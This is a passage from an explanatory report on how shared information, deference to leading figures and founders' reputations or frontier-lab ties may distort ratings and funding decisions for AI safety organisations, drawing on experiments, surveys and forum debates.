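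Experts in other fields also agree strongly. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between doctors' estimates of patients' chances of survival, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They conclude that it often isn't worth consulting many experts. But these are correlations between opinions, and the experts may agree partly because they are right. Using 0.8 as ρ in the formula could make a panel of good experts look nearly worthless.

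According to Broomell and Budescu, the psychologist Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding someone whose opinions are less correlated with the other panel members' can improve the average more than adding the most accurate person available.

In the example with variances of 1, 1 and 2, the average of the twenty existing raters, or insiders, has an error variance of 1.10. A twenty-first insider would reduce it by only 0.005. Suppose the donor can instead ask an outsider who knows the field less well. Her error variance is 4, compared with an insider's 3, but she shares none of her error with the other raters. Adding her rating to the average with equal weight would reduce the error variance by 0.09, nearly twenty times as much as adding another insider's. The average of four such outsiders would be as accurate as the average of an unlimited number of insiders.

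Outsiders who don't share the error are hard to find. Someone from another field may have read the same newspaper profile of the founder. An outsider who knows almost nothing doesn't help either, even if she is independent. If her error variance were 50, giving her rating equal weight would make the average slightly worse.

### Counting the same information twice

Donors could in principle correct for shared information by giving repeated opinions less weight. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people do this when they know exactly how the repetition arises.

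Participants had to estimate a hidden number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally accurate estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. Participants knew this and had answered practice questions about it.

In one round the four computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the hidden estimates by doubling each report and subtracting 12, so 10.5 becomes 9. Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives 9.88, which is too high because A's 12 is in all of them.

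Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 meant giving the correct answer and 1 meant taking the simple average of the estimates. The median was 0.05 among those who saw the independent estimates and 0.68 among those who saw the repeated ones. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference. The median was also about the same, at 0.69, when participants traded on the estimates in an experimental market and learned the true number after each round.

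The medians combine two groups of people. About 17% of those who saw repeated information came close to the correct answer. The other 83% gave answers that were, on average, about four-fifths of the way from the correct answer to the simple average.

The simple average gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight and each of the others 12.5%. This makes it only as accurate as 2.3 independent estimates, although the donor could recover all four from what is on the screen. The effective number of raters therefore depends on both the raters and how the donor uses their ratings.

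Most participants could do the arithmetic but didn't think to. In a simpler version of the task the median error disappeared, and drawing attention to the repetition had large effects. A donor who asks each adviser "who else did you talk to about this?" might therefore avoid some double-counting. The experiment didn't involve choosing a charity, so this is only a plausible extension of the result.

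Double-counting is probably harder to avoid in real grantmaking. A donor may hear from a well-connected researcher and from three evaluators who have each spoken to that researcher. Unlike the participants, the donor doesn't know how much weight each evaluator gave to the conversation, so she can't subtract the researcher's influence. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for shared information, but they need some evidence of who shares what. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann also found double-counting in a more familiar setting, when they asked people to predict German economic growth from two newspaper articles about overlapping forecasts.

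### Do a guru's followers count?

Philosophers have argued about whether a dependent opinion is evidence at all. The question matters to a donor who finds that nineteen raters agree with one leading figure and suspects they are deferring to that person.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a non-expert should choose between experts who disagree. Counting how many people agree with each expert can mislead. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The guru's opinion seems no more credible with a thousand such followers than with ten. Goldman makes the same point about a small elite whose members shape everyone else's opinions, and about a rumour that several people repeat without checking.

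Suppose a leading figure is right about a group 70% of the time, like the funders in the cascade example. A follower who always agrees will do so whether the figure is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement leaves the chance that the figure is right at 70%. Agreement from an equally accurate rater who judged independently would raise it to 84%.

Goldman extends the argument to credentials, assuming that established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that the authorities consider fundamental. A donor who chooses raters by credentials may therefore be choosing people who already agree with one another.

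In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide between them, but rejects the general principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument for this principle depends on an illegitimate assumption.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also rejected the principle, in 2013. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. If Chad checked Beth's working before copying, his answer is some evidence that she is right. Even if he checked only that Beth is usually good at logic, his decision to copy her rather than Anna is evidence that she is reliable. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. She agrees that Chad adds nothing if he copies blindly.

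In the example of the leading figure, too, agreement from a follower of this kind can provide some evidence. Suppose she looks into each case and agrees 90% of the time when the leading figure is right and 60% of the time when the figure is wrong. Her agreement raises the chance that the leading figure is right from 70% to 78%. That is a smaller increase than an independent rater's agreement would produce, but a larger one than a blind follower's would.

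In the formula, Goldman's guru and followers have a ρ of 1, so the effective number is 1 however many followers there are. Coady and Lackey describe people whose ρ is below 1, which makes the effective number higher than 1, though perhaps not far above it. If ρ is 0.8, the guru and nineteen followers are together equivalent to 1.23 independent raters, and a million followers would raise this only to 1.25. The followers add evidence, as Lackey says, but Goldman is right that their number hardly matters.

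The formula can also overstate how much evidence followers add, because it assumes that everyone is equally accurate. Suppose a follower copies the guru's scores carelessly and sometimes writes down the wrong number. The correlation between her errors and the guru's is then below 1, but her scores differ from the guru's only by random mistakes. A donor who already has the guru's scores should ignore hers. A follower adds evidence only if she is more likely to disagree with the guru when the guru is wrong.

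Barnett defends the principle against Lackey with a case in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge it by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and everyone else says it is male. Barnett argues that the chicken is equally likely to be either, because everyone who judged by the strut was bound to give the same answer.

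Barnett defines one opinion as completely dependent on another if anyone who knew the second could predict the first with certainty. This covers gurus and their followers, but also people who have never met but were trained in the same method. This definition is the more useful one for AI safety, because a donor who confirmed that the raters had never spoken to each other might wrongly conclude that their opinions were independent.

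Lackey's argument about choosing whom to trust works best when people choose for different reasons. Suppose nineteen raters each checked different past judgments by the same leading figure and then decided to trust that person. Their decisions would be good evidence that the figure is reliable. If they all relied on the figure's reputation instead, the errors in their decisions would be correlated too, and the formula would apply to those decisions as it does to ratings.

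## Do people in AI safety follow the stated views of a few leading figures?

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI safety raters score a group differently after hearing what a leading figure thinks of it. Most of the direct evidence on deference concerns forecasts and priorities, not ratings of groups, and comes from small surveys whose respondents chose to take part. It suggests that many people rely on a few well-known forecasters to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. People disagree so much about which work is worth funding that the whole field can't be copying one person, though they could still be copying someone within their own camp.

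### Whose forecasts do people rely on?

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level, such as being able to do most people's jobs. Raters need one, at least implicitly, because research that takes fifteen years is worth little if the danger arrives in five. If raters all take their timelines from the same forecaster, they will make the same mistakes about which groups can finish their research in time.

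Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quote a timeline have formed an independent impression. The rest may be treating one another's forecasts as separate evidence when they all trace back to about ten people. This would make the field too confident in its timelines, and people who talk to each other a lot could settle on similar dates for no good reason. Clarke had no data for this at the time.

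In a reply to Clarke, Evan Gaensbauer recalled a similar case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told Gaensbauer that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, because smart people they trusted were saying so. Gaensbauer asked further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer had forgotten what the threshold was but remembered that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The people Gaensbauer spoke to were therefore repeating roughly one opinion, though it was well informed.

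Clarke then surveyed 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a site for effective altruism (EA), the movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good (Clarke, 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). In October 2022, they named the three people they deferred to most on timelines. They could also name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third barely changed the results.

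Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano into one Open Philanthropy cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Three of the five people named most often may therefore share some errors.

A hypothetical example shows how much deference could matter. Suppose 90 people each give a timeline. Thirty work it out independently, and the other sixty copy five leading forecasters, with twelve people copying each. If all the original forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average of the 90 is as accurate as the average of about 11 independent forecasts. If three of the five leading forecasters make identical errors, that number falls to only about 5. This happens even though a third of the group thinks independently, because the average counts each independent person's forecast once and each leading forecaster's twelve times.

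The survey doesn't provide the real numbers for this calculation because respondents were asked whom they deferred to, but not how much. Someone who adjusted their forecast slightly towards Cotra's therefore counts the same as someone who copied it. Asking respondents for three names may also have made deference look more common than it was.

Other problems with the survey probably made deference look rarer. Anyone could respond, and Clarke suspected that people with their own view were keener to respond because having your own view is "cool". Another reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent thought they had probably named themselves as the person they deferred to, but on reflection doubted that their view was independent. They had picked up much of it from the people around them, who had absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

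This is fairly good evidence that a handful of people influenced active forum users in 2022, but weak evidence about anyone else. Clarke collected the answers the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. A better test would track the same people's AI timelines over several years. If their forecasts changed whenever a leading forecaster announced a new date, even when no new evidence about AI had come out, that would be hard to explain without deference.

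### A dispute over a survey of leaders

Deference on priorities would affect ratings more directly than deference on dates, because a rater who thinks a problem is unimportant will give low scores to every group working on it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for people working on risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, asked attendees which problems should get more resources. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

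The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by AI systems themselves, which is often considered the field's central problem. The average answer was −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

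The organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the field. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain set of ideas. The critic added that, before the poll, the organisers had asked attendees to read memos by high-status people, several of which promoted work on human takeover. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and related risks.

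One of the organisers replied that they had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from AI that does what its owners want received many votes, while some of the recommended memos received fewer. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before engaging with the memos, but did not have the full data. The organiser accepted that the effect was real, but thought it was smaller than the critic implied.

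Ordering memos by votes doesn't rule out influence and could even increase it. In the music-market experiment, downloads became more concentrated on a few hits when the researchers listed the songs by popularity. The votes do show that the organisers didn't choose the winners, which answers part of the criticism.

To find out whether the memos changed the answers, someone would need to know when each attendee took the survey and when they opened each memo. Even then the estimate would be rough, because if 30 people had answered before reading and 29 after, a gap of up to about 23 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The early respondents might also have differed from the late ones in other ways. It would be better to ask the same people twice, or to choose at random who received the survey before the memos.

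If attendees changed their minds after reading a memo, they might have been persuaded by good arguments rather than deferring to the author. The organisers could test this by giving some attendees the memos without the authors' names. If the named versions changed opinions more, reputation would probably be the reason.

To settle the complaint about who was invited, the organisers would have to ask the same questions of people outside the event, such as a random sample of staff at AI safety organisations. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that might be missing, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee replied that about half of them had been decently represented.

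The choice of panel can change the result. *What is the alignment community thinking*, by CaML, a group that works on making AI compassionate, compares a panel of 14 researchers with users of the EA Forum. CaML asked both groups whether reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale should take priority over reducing the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum users −1.2. One reader counted about five of the 14 as mainly researchers on the welfare of animals or digital minds. A donor who heard only that "the experts" favoured work on suffering would not know that this mostly reflected who was on the panel.

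The Summit's attendees agreed much less about how great the danger is. Their estimates of the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Their estimates would not have differed so much if they had all been repeating one leading figure.

The attendees' timelines were closer together. When asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of being able to do over 90% of jobs, the middle half gave years between 2031 and 2036. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked a much larger group of AI researchers about full automation, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Deference could explain why the attendees agreed more, but so could selection. The larger survey also used a more demanding definition, and AI progressed for more than two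 years between the two surveys.

### How far people disagree about what to fund

Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog with experience in AI safety, and especially in grantmaking, how much they valued various things the field could buy. They measured value in extra researchers graduating from a training programme such as MATS, so a respondent might say that one new journalist covering AI was worth two new researchers. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, dropping most of the others because the respondent had failed a comprehension question.

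One item was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answers implied that an extra researcher was worth $125,000, but Alexander warned that the estimates behind this figure varied widely. They would have varied less if the field agreed on what a researcher is worth.

Some of the spread probably came from unclear questions. For instance, respondents had to value an improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy, and commenters disagreed about what that meant. One reader calculated that, in the survey results, this improvement was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, and considered that absurdly low given the power of the US government.

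Alexander also tried giving more weight to respondents who had more experience or whom he respected or trusted more, and the results hardly changed. They would also have stayed the same if everyone else had copied the prominent respondents, so this does not show that prominent people lack special influence. The only evidence against deference here is the wide spread of answers.

Even a wide spread of answers could come from deference within separate camps. If fifty people belonged to five camps and each repeated their camp's leader, their answers would look varied but contain only five opinions. Another reader who analysed Alexander's data found that people who supported one kind of policy work tended to support others, and that the same was true of outreach and of technical research. Camps could produce that pattern, but so could fifty people who each thought carefully and had consistent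 views.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a series based on 17 interviews with experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. This is evidence that the experts don't all follow one another, but it doesn't show how the rest of the field forms its views, because experts are the people others would defer to. A reader commenting on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* also questioned how intellectually independent the interviewees were of Open Philanthropy.

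Four of the seventeen people interviewed for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* were worried about deference and thought that many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves. The other thirteen may have disagreed or not brought it up.

### When researchers rate the same work

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, ran two small exercises that come closer to peer ratings. In one, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers compared 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding text on information theory. Each researcher saw two pieces at a time in an app and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other.

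The researchers ranked the pieces fairly similarly but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable the best ones were. The top piece was about 130,000 times as valuable as the bottom one according to Fin Moorhouse's answers, and about 4 trillion times as valuable according to Gavin Leech's.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring pieces implied that one piece was worth 400 times as much as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said it was worth 33 times as much. Sempere concluded that even respected researchers' estimates are very noisy, and suspected that funders' estimates are too.

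The disagreement over amounts makes it unlikely that the six were copying numbers from a common source. But it is weaker evidence against deference than it looks, because all six could have started from the same leading figure's opinion and still given very different answers if they were bad at turning it into numbers. The agreement on order doesn't show deference either, since most people would rank Shannon above a forum comment without deferring to anyone.

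In the other exercise, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers how valuable nine actual grants had turned out to be. He chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and at least four of them had also taken part in the earlier exercise. The researchers estimated each grant's value by two methods, made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated again.

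Before the discussion, a single researcher's ranges under the two methods often did not overlap, but afterward different researchers' ranges mostly overlapped. Overlap is a lenient test of agreement, though. For one grant, a researcher's range of −16 to 54 units of value overlapped with another's range of 41 to 124. A third range, from 0.1 to 1,000, was wide enough to overlap with almost any other.

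Sempere suggests that the estimates may have clustered because the researchers had learned the same facts, or because of social pressure and groupthink. They may also have worked out who knew most about each grant and followed that person, which could have improved the estimates. He considers the agreement a weak sign of accuracy and proposes having a separate group estimate the same grants independently. Without that second group, we can't tell whether the researchers agreed because they had learned the same things or because they deferred to one another.

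One of the two methods measured grants against a leading figure's work. The researchers compared the grants in each category with a reference grant, then compared the reference grants with "one year of Paul Christiano's work". If they all overrated Christiano, they would all overestimate how much any grant reduced the risk, but this needn't bias comparisons between grants, because every grant is measured against the same work.

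Leading figures may also gain influence over ratings without anyone deliberately copying them. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and *How do we know that good research is good* argues that calling such research "good" can so far only mean that people in the field expect it to help. When others rate a researcher's work highly, that researcher gains respect, and their own ratings then count for more. The essay compares this to PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

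Here is an invented example of how this could go wrong. Five researchers work on approach X and five on approach Y, and all ten vote on which is better. Everyone backs their own approach except one Y researcher, who prefers X, so X wins by 6 votes to 4. In the next round, the X researchers share 6 votes and the Y researchers share 4, to reflect the respect they have gained or lost, and this reallocation repeats after each round. Nobody changes their mind or sees new evidence, but because of that one Y researcher's preference, X gets 6.8 votes in the second round, 7.4 in the third and about 9.5 out of 10 by the tenth.

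Real influence won't follow such a mechanical rule. According to the essay, weighting opinions by respect may be the best method available when there is no direct feedback, but the method gets worse as people defer more and contribute fewer judgments of their own.

A commenter objected that people can agree without relying on anyone's status. If several people multiply 67 by 23 and get different answers, they can show their working until everyone accepts the right one. The commenter thought alignment research should proceed the same way, and that agreement based on status was a failure. The essay's author doubted that the comparison extends to research this uncertain. The two disagree about how far raters can check the reasons for a claim, which probably varies a great deal between projects.

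### The argument over deference

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether they defer too much. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, thinks the right amount depends on how much someone knows. A newcomer with little time does well to give to charities that full-time researchers recommend. But Joey describes an invented donor, Sally, who has worked in the movement for years and knows of promising projects that most people have missed. She spends dozens of hours looking into them, then splits her donation evenly between established funds because she assumes their managers know better. If everyone like Sally does this, only a few people are left to notice what the funds overlook.

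Stefan Schubert replied that many effective altruists defer too little. He thinks that, as a first approximation, people shouldn't give their own beliefs more weight than other people's, and that most give their own far too much. He often sees people criticise long-standing practices without asking whether those who have thought about them for longer might have had good reasons.

Joey answered that breaking with the consensus can occasionally have very large benefits, and cited two organisations that experienced people had advised against, Charity Entrepreneurship and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed five months after that reply, and a court convicted its founder of fraud, so that example now supports Schubert's argument. Individual successes and failures can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has counted how often ignoring the consensus succeeded.

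Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters whom Clarke's respondents named most often, thought that people should defer less on average, and said that deference on AI timelines had frustrated him. But he doubted that effective altruists defer more than other groups, such as graduate or law students, and thought they may just be more open about it. Another commenter replied that effective altruists still defer a lot by their own standards.

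A commenter called Emrik proposed that how much people defer should depend on their role. People who allocate money should defer whenever others are better informed, because their decisions need to be as accurate as possible. People who look for new ideas should avoid converging on the same beliefs, since the field gains if they search in different places. Forecasters and other experts should try to be safe for others to defer to. Emrik added that people who often defer may not be. These roles can conflict in AI safety, where a grantmaker may both allocate money and advise other donors.

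Emrik also objected to giving everyone's opinion equal weight. Suppose two people both start with odds of 1 to 6 (14%) that a claim is true and then examine unrelated evidence. One ends up at 2 to 1 (67%) and the other at 1 to 2 (33%). Averaging the probabilities gives 50%. But the first person's evidence multiplied the odds by 12 and the second person's by 3, so together they should multiply the odds by 36, giving 6 to 1 (86%). The more confident person should become more confident on hearing the lower number, because it also reflects evidence for the claim. Someone who hears only "33%" can't do this calculation, because it requires knowing where the other person started and that their evidence doesn't overlap.

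Another commenter imagined a researcher at MIRI who does original work but gets 80% of their outside input from colleagues there. Kokotajlo called this a filter bubble rather than deference, and said that people at MIRI defer less than almost anyone. The distinction matters much less to a donor than to someone trying to improve their own thinking, because researchers' errors are correlated in both cases.

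Those who defer to "the field" may also be wrong about what the field thinks. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* draws on responses from about 375 alignment researchers and effective altruists. The alignment researchers tended not to see making AI more capable and making it safe as mutually exclusive, but they predicted that their community would. A rater who marked a group down because of this supposed consensus would be deferring to a view that the researchers generally didn't hold.

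In a discussion of *Broad timelines*, one participant said they usually state probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring to others, to avoid contributing to a cascade. They added that they can't fully separate their own view from deference, because that view comes from talking to many other people.

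## Do founders' reputations and ties to frontier labs raise the ratings of AI safety groups?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varied a founder's name or lab ties and measured the effect on an AI safety group's rating. The evidence consists of documents, such as rejection letters and funders' policies, and testimony from people who gave or received ratings, many of whom had a stake in the outcome. Their accounts make it likely that being known to raters helps a group, but can't show how much. In some cases, close ties or a controversial reputation cost a group money.

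The nearest experiment, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), tested an AI system that judges which of two research ideas will work better. The researchers added the names of ten famous labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the summaries of the losing ideas. The system's accuracy held up, which suggests that the names did not sway it. By contrast, most of the AI models in Zhao and colleagues' simulation gave papers higher ratings when told that the author was famous. Both results are weak evidence about how people rate organisations.

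### What one recommender noticed

Zvi Mowshowitz first served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021, when six recommenders helped to allocate $9.6 million. He wrote afterwards that they hadn't had time to look properly at every reasonable applicant. They investigated only some groups, and usually one person spent a few hours on each. Otherwise they relied largely on their existing impressions of organisations and people, because these were quick to use and they had nothing better.

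Mowshowitz told future applicants that associating with insiders would help them. Insiders hear about the fund and learn what it looks for. Recommenders who know an applicant, or trust someone who does, can skip a lot of checking. Groups with an effective altruism (EA) label also got the benefit of the doubt, partly because recommenders expected them to follow the rules. Of these advantages, the label's is the closest to a pure effect of reputation, since knowing an applicant personally can be good evidence about them.

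Groups with EA branding received most of the money. This doesn't prove favouritism, because they may also have submitted most of the good applications. Mowshowitz isn't an effective altruist and has deep disagreements with the movement, which may have influenced his account. But he praised the other recommenders' honesty and effort, and he was describing the weaknesses of a process he had taken part in.

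In 2021, SFF had more money than it could spend well. Each recommender would have returned a substantial part of it if given the whole sum. Applicants therefore mostly had to meet a minimum standard. A good reputation could decide whether a group got a grant at all, because even a vague remark that the group might not be competent could seriously hurt its chances.

By 2026 the problem had reversed, and Mowshowitz would have liked his choices to receive far more money than the round had to give. When money is that short, a reputation that gets one group funded is more likely to leave another without money. Recommenders had better software, including AI tools, and he had evaluated many of the applicants before, but he still felt short of time. He thought his general description from 2021 was still highly relevant, but he didn't say whether knowing the recommenders helped applicants as much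 as it had then.

### When ties or reputation count against a group

Being too close to a recommender can reduce a group's funding. In 2021 Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the application by Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, because of a conflict of interest. He wasn't sure this was necessary, and he believed it cost Lightcone a decent amount of money that he would otherwise have given. He also recused himself from the Median Foundation's application, which he agreed was necessary.

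A group can lose all its funding to a recusal under the S-process, because the process lets one recommender fund a group alone. Suppose one of six recommenders would give a group $300,000 and the others would give nothing. If that recommender has to step aside, the group gets nothing. If the fund averaged scores instead, and the supporter gave the group 9 out of 10 while the others gave it 5, recusal would lower its average only from 5.7 to 5.

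Ties to a funder's staff can have a similar effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes such ties at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded that center and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in 2024 that METR and the center had mostly tried to avoid taking Coefficient's money, to limit conflicts of interest. He thought they had received a very large share of other funders' money as a result. But another participant in the discussion listed METR among Coefficient's main grantees, so it is unclear how consistently METR avoided the money.

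People can also lose a grant because of their public statements. SFF announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September. Three days later, according to Manifund, it withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. The timing suggests that the statements changed the decision, rather than a new assessment of his research. But SFF was deciding whom it wanted to support, which is different from giving the research itself a lower rating.

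### Three reasons a lab tie might help

If raters do give higher scores to groups whose founders have worked at a frontier lab, there are three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The lab's name might impress raters, they might know the founder personally, or the founder might have useful skills or access.

| Explanation | Who would give the higher score | Which projects would benefit | If raters couldn't see the lab's name |
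|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | raters who admire the lab, even if they have never met the founder | any | the advantage would disappear |
| Personal acquaintance | raters who know the founder or trust someone who does | any | friends would still recognise the founder |
| Real advantages | any well-informed rater | those that need the skills or access | ratings would become less accurate |

The earlier experiment on conference papers found an advantage for authors at top companies, which is consistent with a prestige effect. In AI safety, though, a lab job doesn't guarantee access to every venue. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

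Prestige may matter more when a lab restricts what its staff can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects researchers took on. If a founder did their best work inside a lab and could never publish it, a rater has little to judge them by except the employer's name and what former colleagues say.

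The case for acquaintance is easier to document. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Altair was hiring, but a grant recommender with over 200 applications has the same reason to prefer familiar people. The article also describes a Bay Area community in which nearly every safety researcher has close friends, colleagues or partners at other safety groups or at the labs. Many lab employees will therefore know the raters, so it is hard to tell whether a high rating reflects prestige or acquaintance. A fairer test would compare founders the rater had met with founders from the same lab the rater had not met.

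Researchers disagree about how much of an advantage a lab provides. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that many feel they must work in industry to study the best models. Yet some lab employees reported having little more access than academics. In the 2024 discussion, one participant argued that most of the remaining safety work required direct use of AI models and was happening at labs. Another replied that better access was overrated, because researchers could do much of the work by prompting public models or studying smaller ones.

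Both could be right about different projects. Testing an unreleased model requires access to it, but studying how a small open model works does not. Founders who have left a lab have usually lost their employee access, so their advantage is more likely to be skills, knowledge and contacts. If a rater gives such a founder a higher score for a project that needs none of these, the more likely explanation is prestige or acquaintance.

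### The critique of Conjecture

Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London, in late 2021. In 2023, critics using the account name Anonymous Omega, who were publishing critiques of prominent AI safety organisations, argued that Conjecture's research was poor. When a reader asked what they meant by "experts", they replied that they didn't put Conjecture on the same level as Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, academic groups such as Berkeley's CHAI, or the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. They said this was mainly because of the low quality of Conjecture's research.

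Only half of the groups on that list are part of frontier labs, so the list isn't clear evidence that ties to a lab raise a group's ratings. It looks more like a ranking by general standing in the field. The critics also claimed that the community didn't see Conjecture as a top research organisation, based on conversations with many senior researchers.

A researcher at CHAI objected to judging expertise by employer. The researcher said that some people at CHAI worked entirely on extreme risks while others hardly thought about safety, so nobody should defer to a CHAI researcher over someone from Conjecture just because of where they worked. The researcher also thought that an expert advising governments mainly needs to understand the problem and the range of opinion about it, and that Leahy understood both fairly well. The critics replied that they had meant the leaders and researchers at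 those organisations, but this still sorts people by employer.

Anonymous Omega added that they were sceptical partly because Conjecture's staff and leaders had a limited research record. A research record is better evidence than a reputation, but Conjecture was less than two years old, and any new group without well-known researchers would have had the same difficulty.

Before publishing, the critics showed a draft to reviewers, especially ones they expected to disagree. The public response was still much more critical than they had expected. Omega attributed this to background knowledge that the critics and reviewers shared but the commenters lacked. If that knowledge was accurate, the commenters were missing real evidence. But if it was partly hearsay about Conjecture, the reviewers may have shared the critics' errors, and choosing people who were likely to disagree wouldn't have fixed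 that.

The critics were anonymous, so readers couldn't use their reputations to judge their claims. One reader complained that whatever trust the critics had earned through their work couldn't support the claims for which the evidence was ambiguous. Another wanted them to disclose their funding and affiliations. Like a grantmaker who wants to know who is applying, these readers wanted to know who was speaking before deciding what to believe, which is reasonable when a claim rests on private conversations that others can't check.

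Habryka disagreed strongly with the critique, but in a reply to Omega in *Omega's Shortform*, he called the section on the character of prominent figures perhaps the most important part. He wanted more scrutiny of this kind, especially after the collapse of FTX. He thought raters should consider who leads a group, as long as they investigate that person instead of relying on the person's standing.

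### Does the largest funder protect the labs?

The 2024 discussion began when a critic argued that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was reluctant to fund people who wanted to stop the AI companies, and suspected that its ties to Anthropic were part of the reason. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

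Habryka thought that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky for a group that wanted the funder's money. Mixing criticism with praise was fine, but telling the company that it was harmful or should stop was not. He thought criticising OpenAI was safe because the funder's relationship with that company had already broken down. If he is right, groups that oppose Anthropic outright would get lower ratings than equally good groups that don't. But he said that the funder had become more reasonable about this, and that its concern for its reputation did more damage elsewhere, for example by keeping it from funding right-leaning policy work.

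He added that he couldn't think of anyone who had created or shaped the field and could still get the funder's money for the work they thought most important. His examples included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If he was right, being a founding figure did not help people get money from the field's largest funder, and it may have hurt those known for controversial opinions.

A participant who worked at a lab called the claim obviously false, because many early researchers now worked for labs or governments and didn't need grants. Habryka acknowledged a few exceptions. He also had a stake in the argument, since Lightcone was one of the organisations that could no longer get the funder's money. Another participant shared much of his disappointment but credited the funder with helping to build the field, and thought its gatekeeping might sometimes have prevented harm.

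Relations seem to have improved since then, at least with Moskovitz, who now helps fund Habryka's Lightcone Commons. According to Manifund, the launch announcement put Moskovitz's tentative contribution to the first round at about $5 million.

Familiarity can also influence which topics get funded. Coefficient Giving says in a call for proposals that its 21 research areas are biased towards ones its evaluators know, and that it will prioritise applications within them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The field could also have become popular because researchers found it promising. If Hendrycks is right, a group could benefit from a lab's prestige by working on a topic its leaders favour, even if the group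 has no lab employees.

### Would written criteria help?

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress, criticised five large funders for rating applications informally: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. All five had turned the group down, and it had shut down. The critic suspected that grantmakers might subtly favour research over advocacy because they were on friendly terms with researchers.

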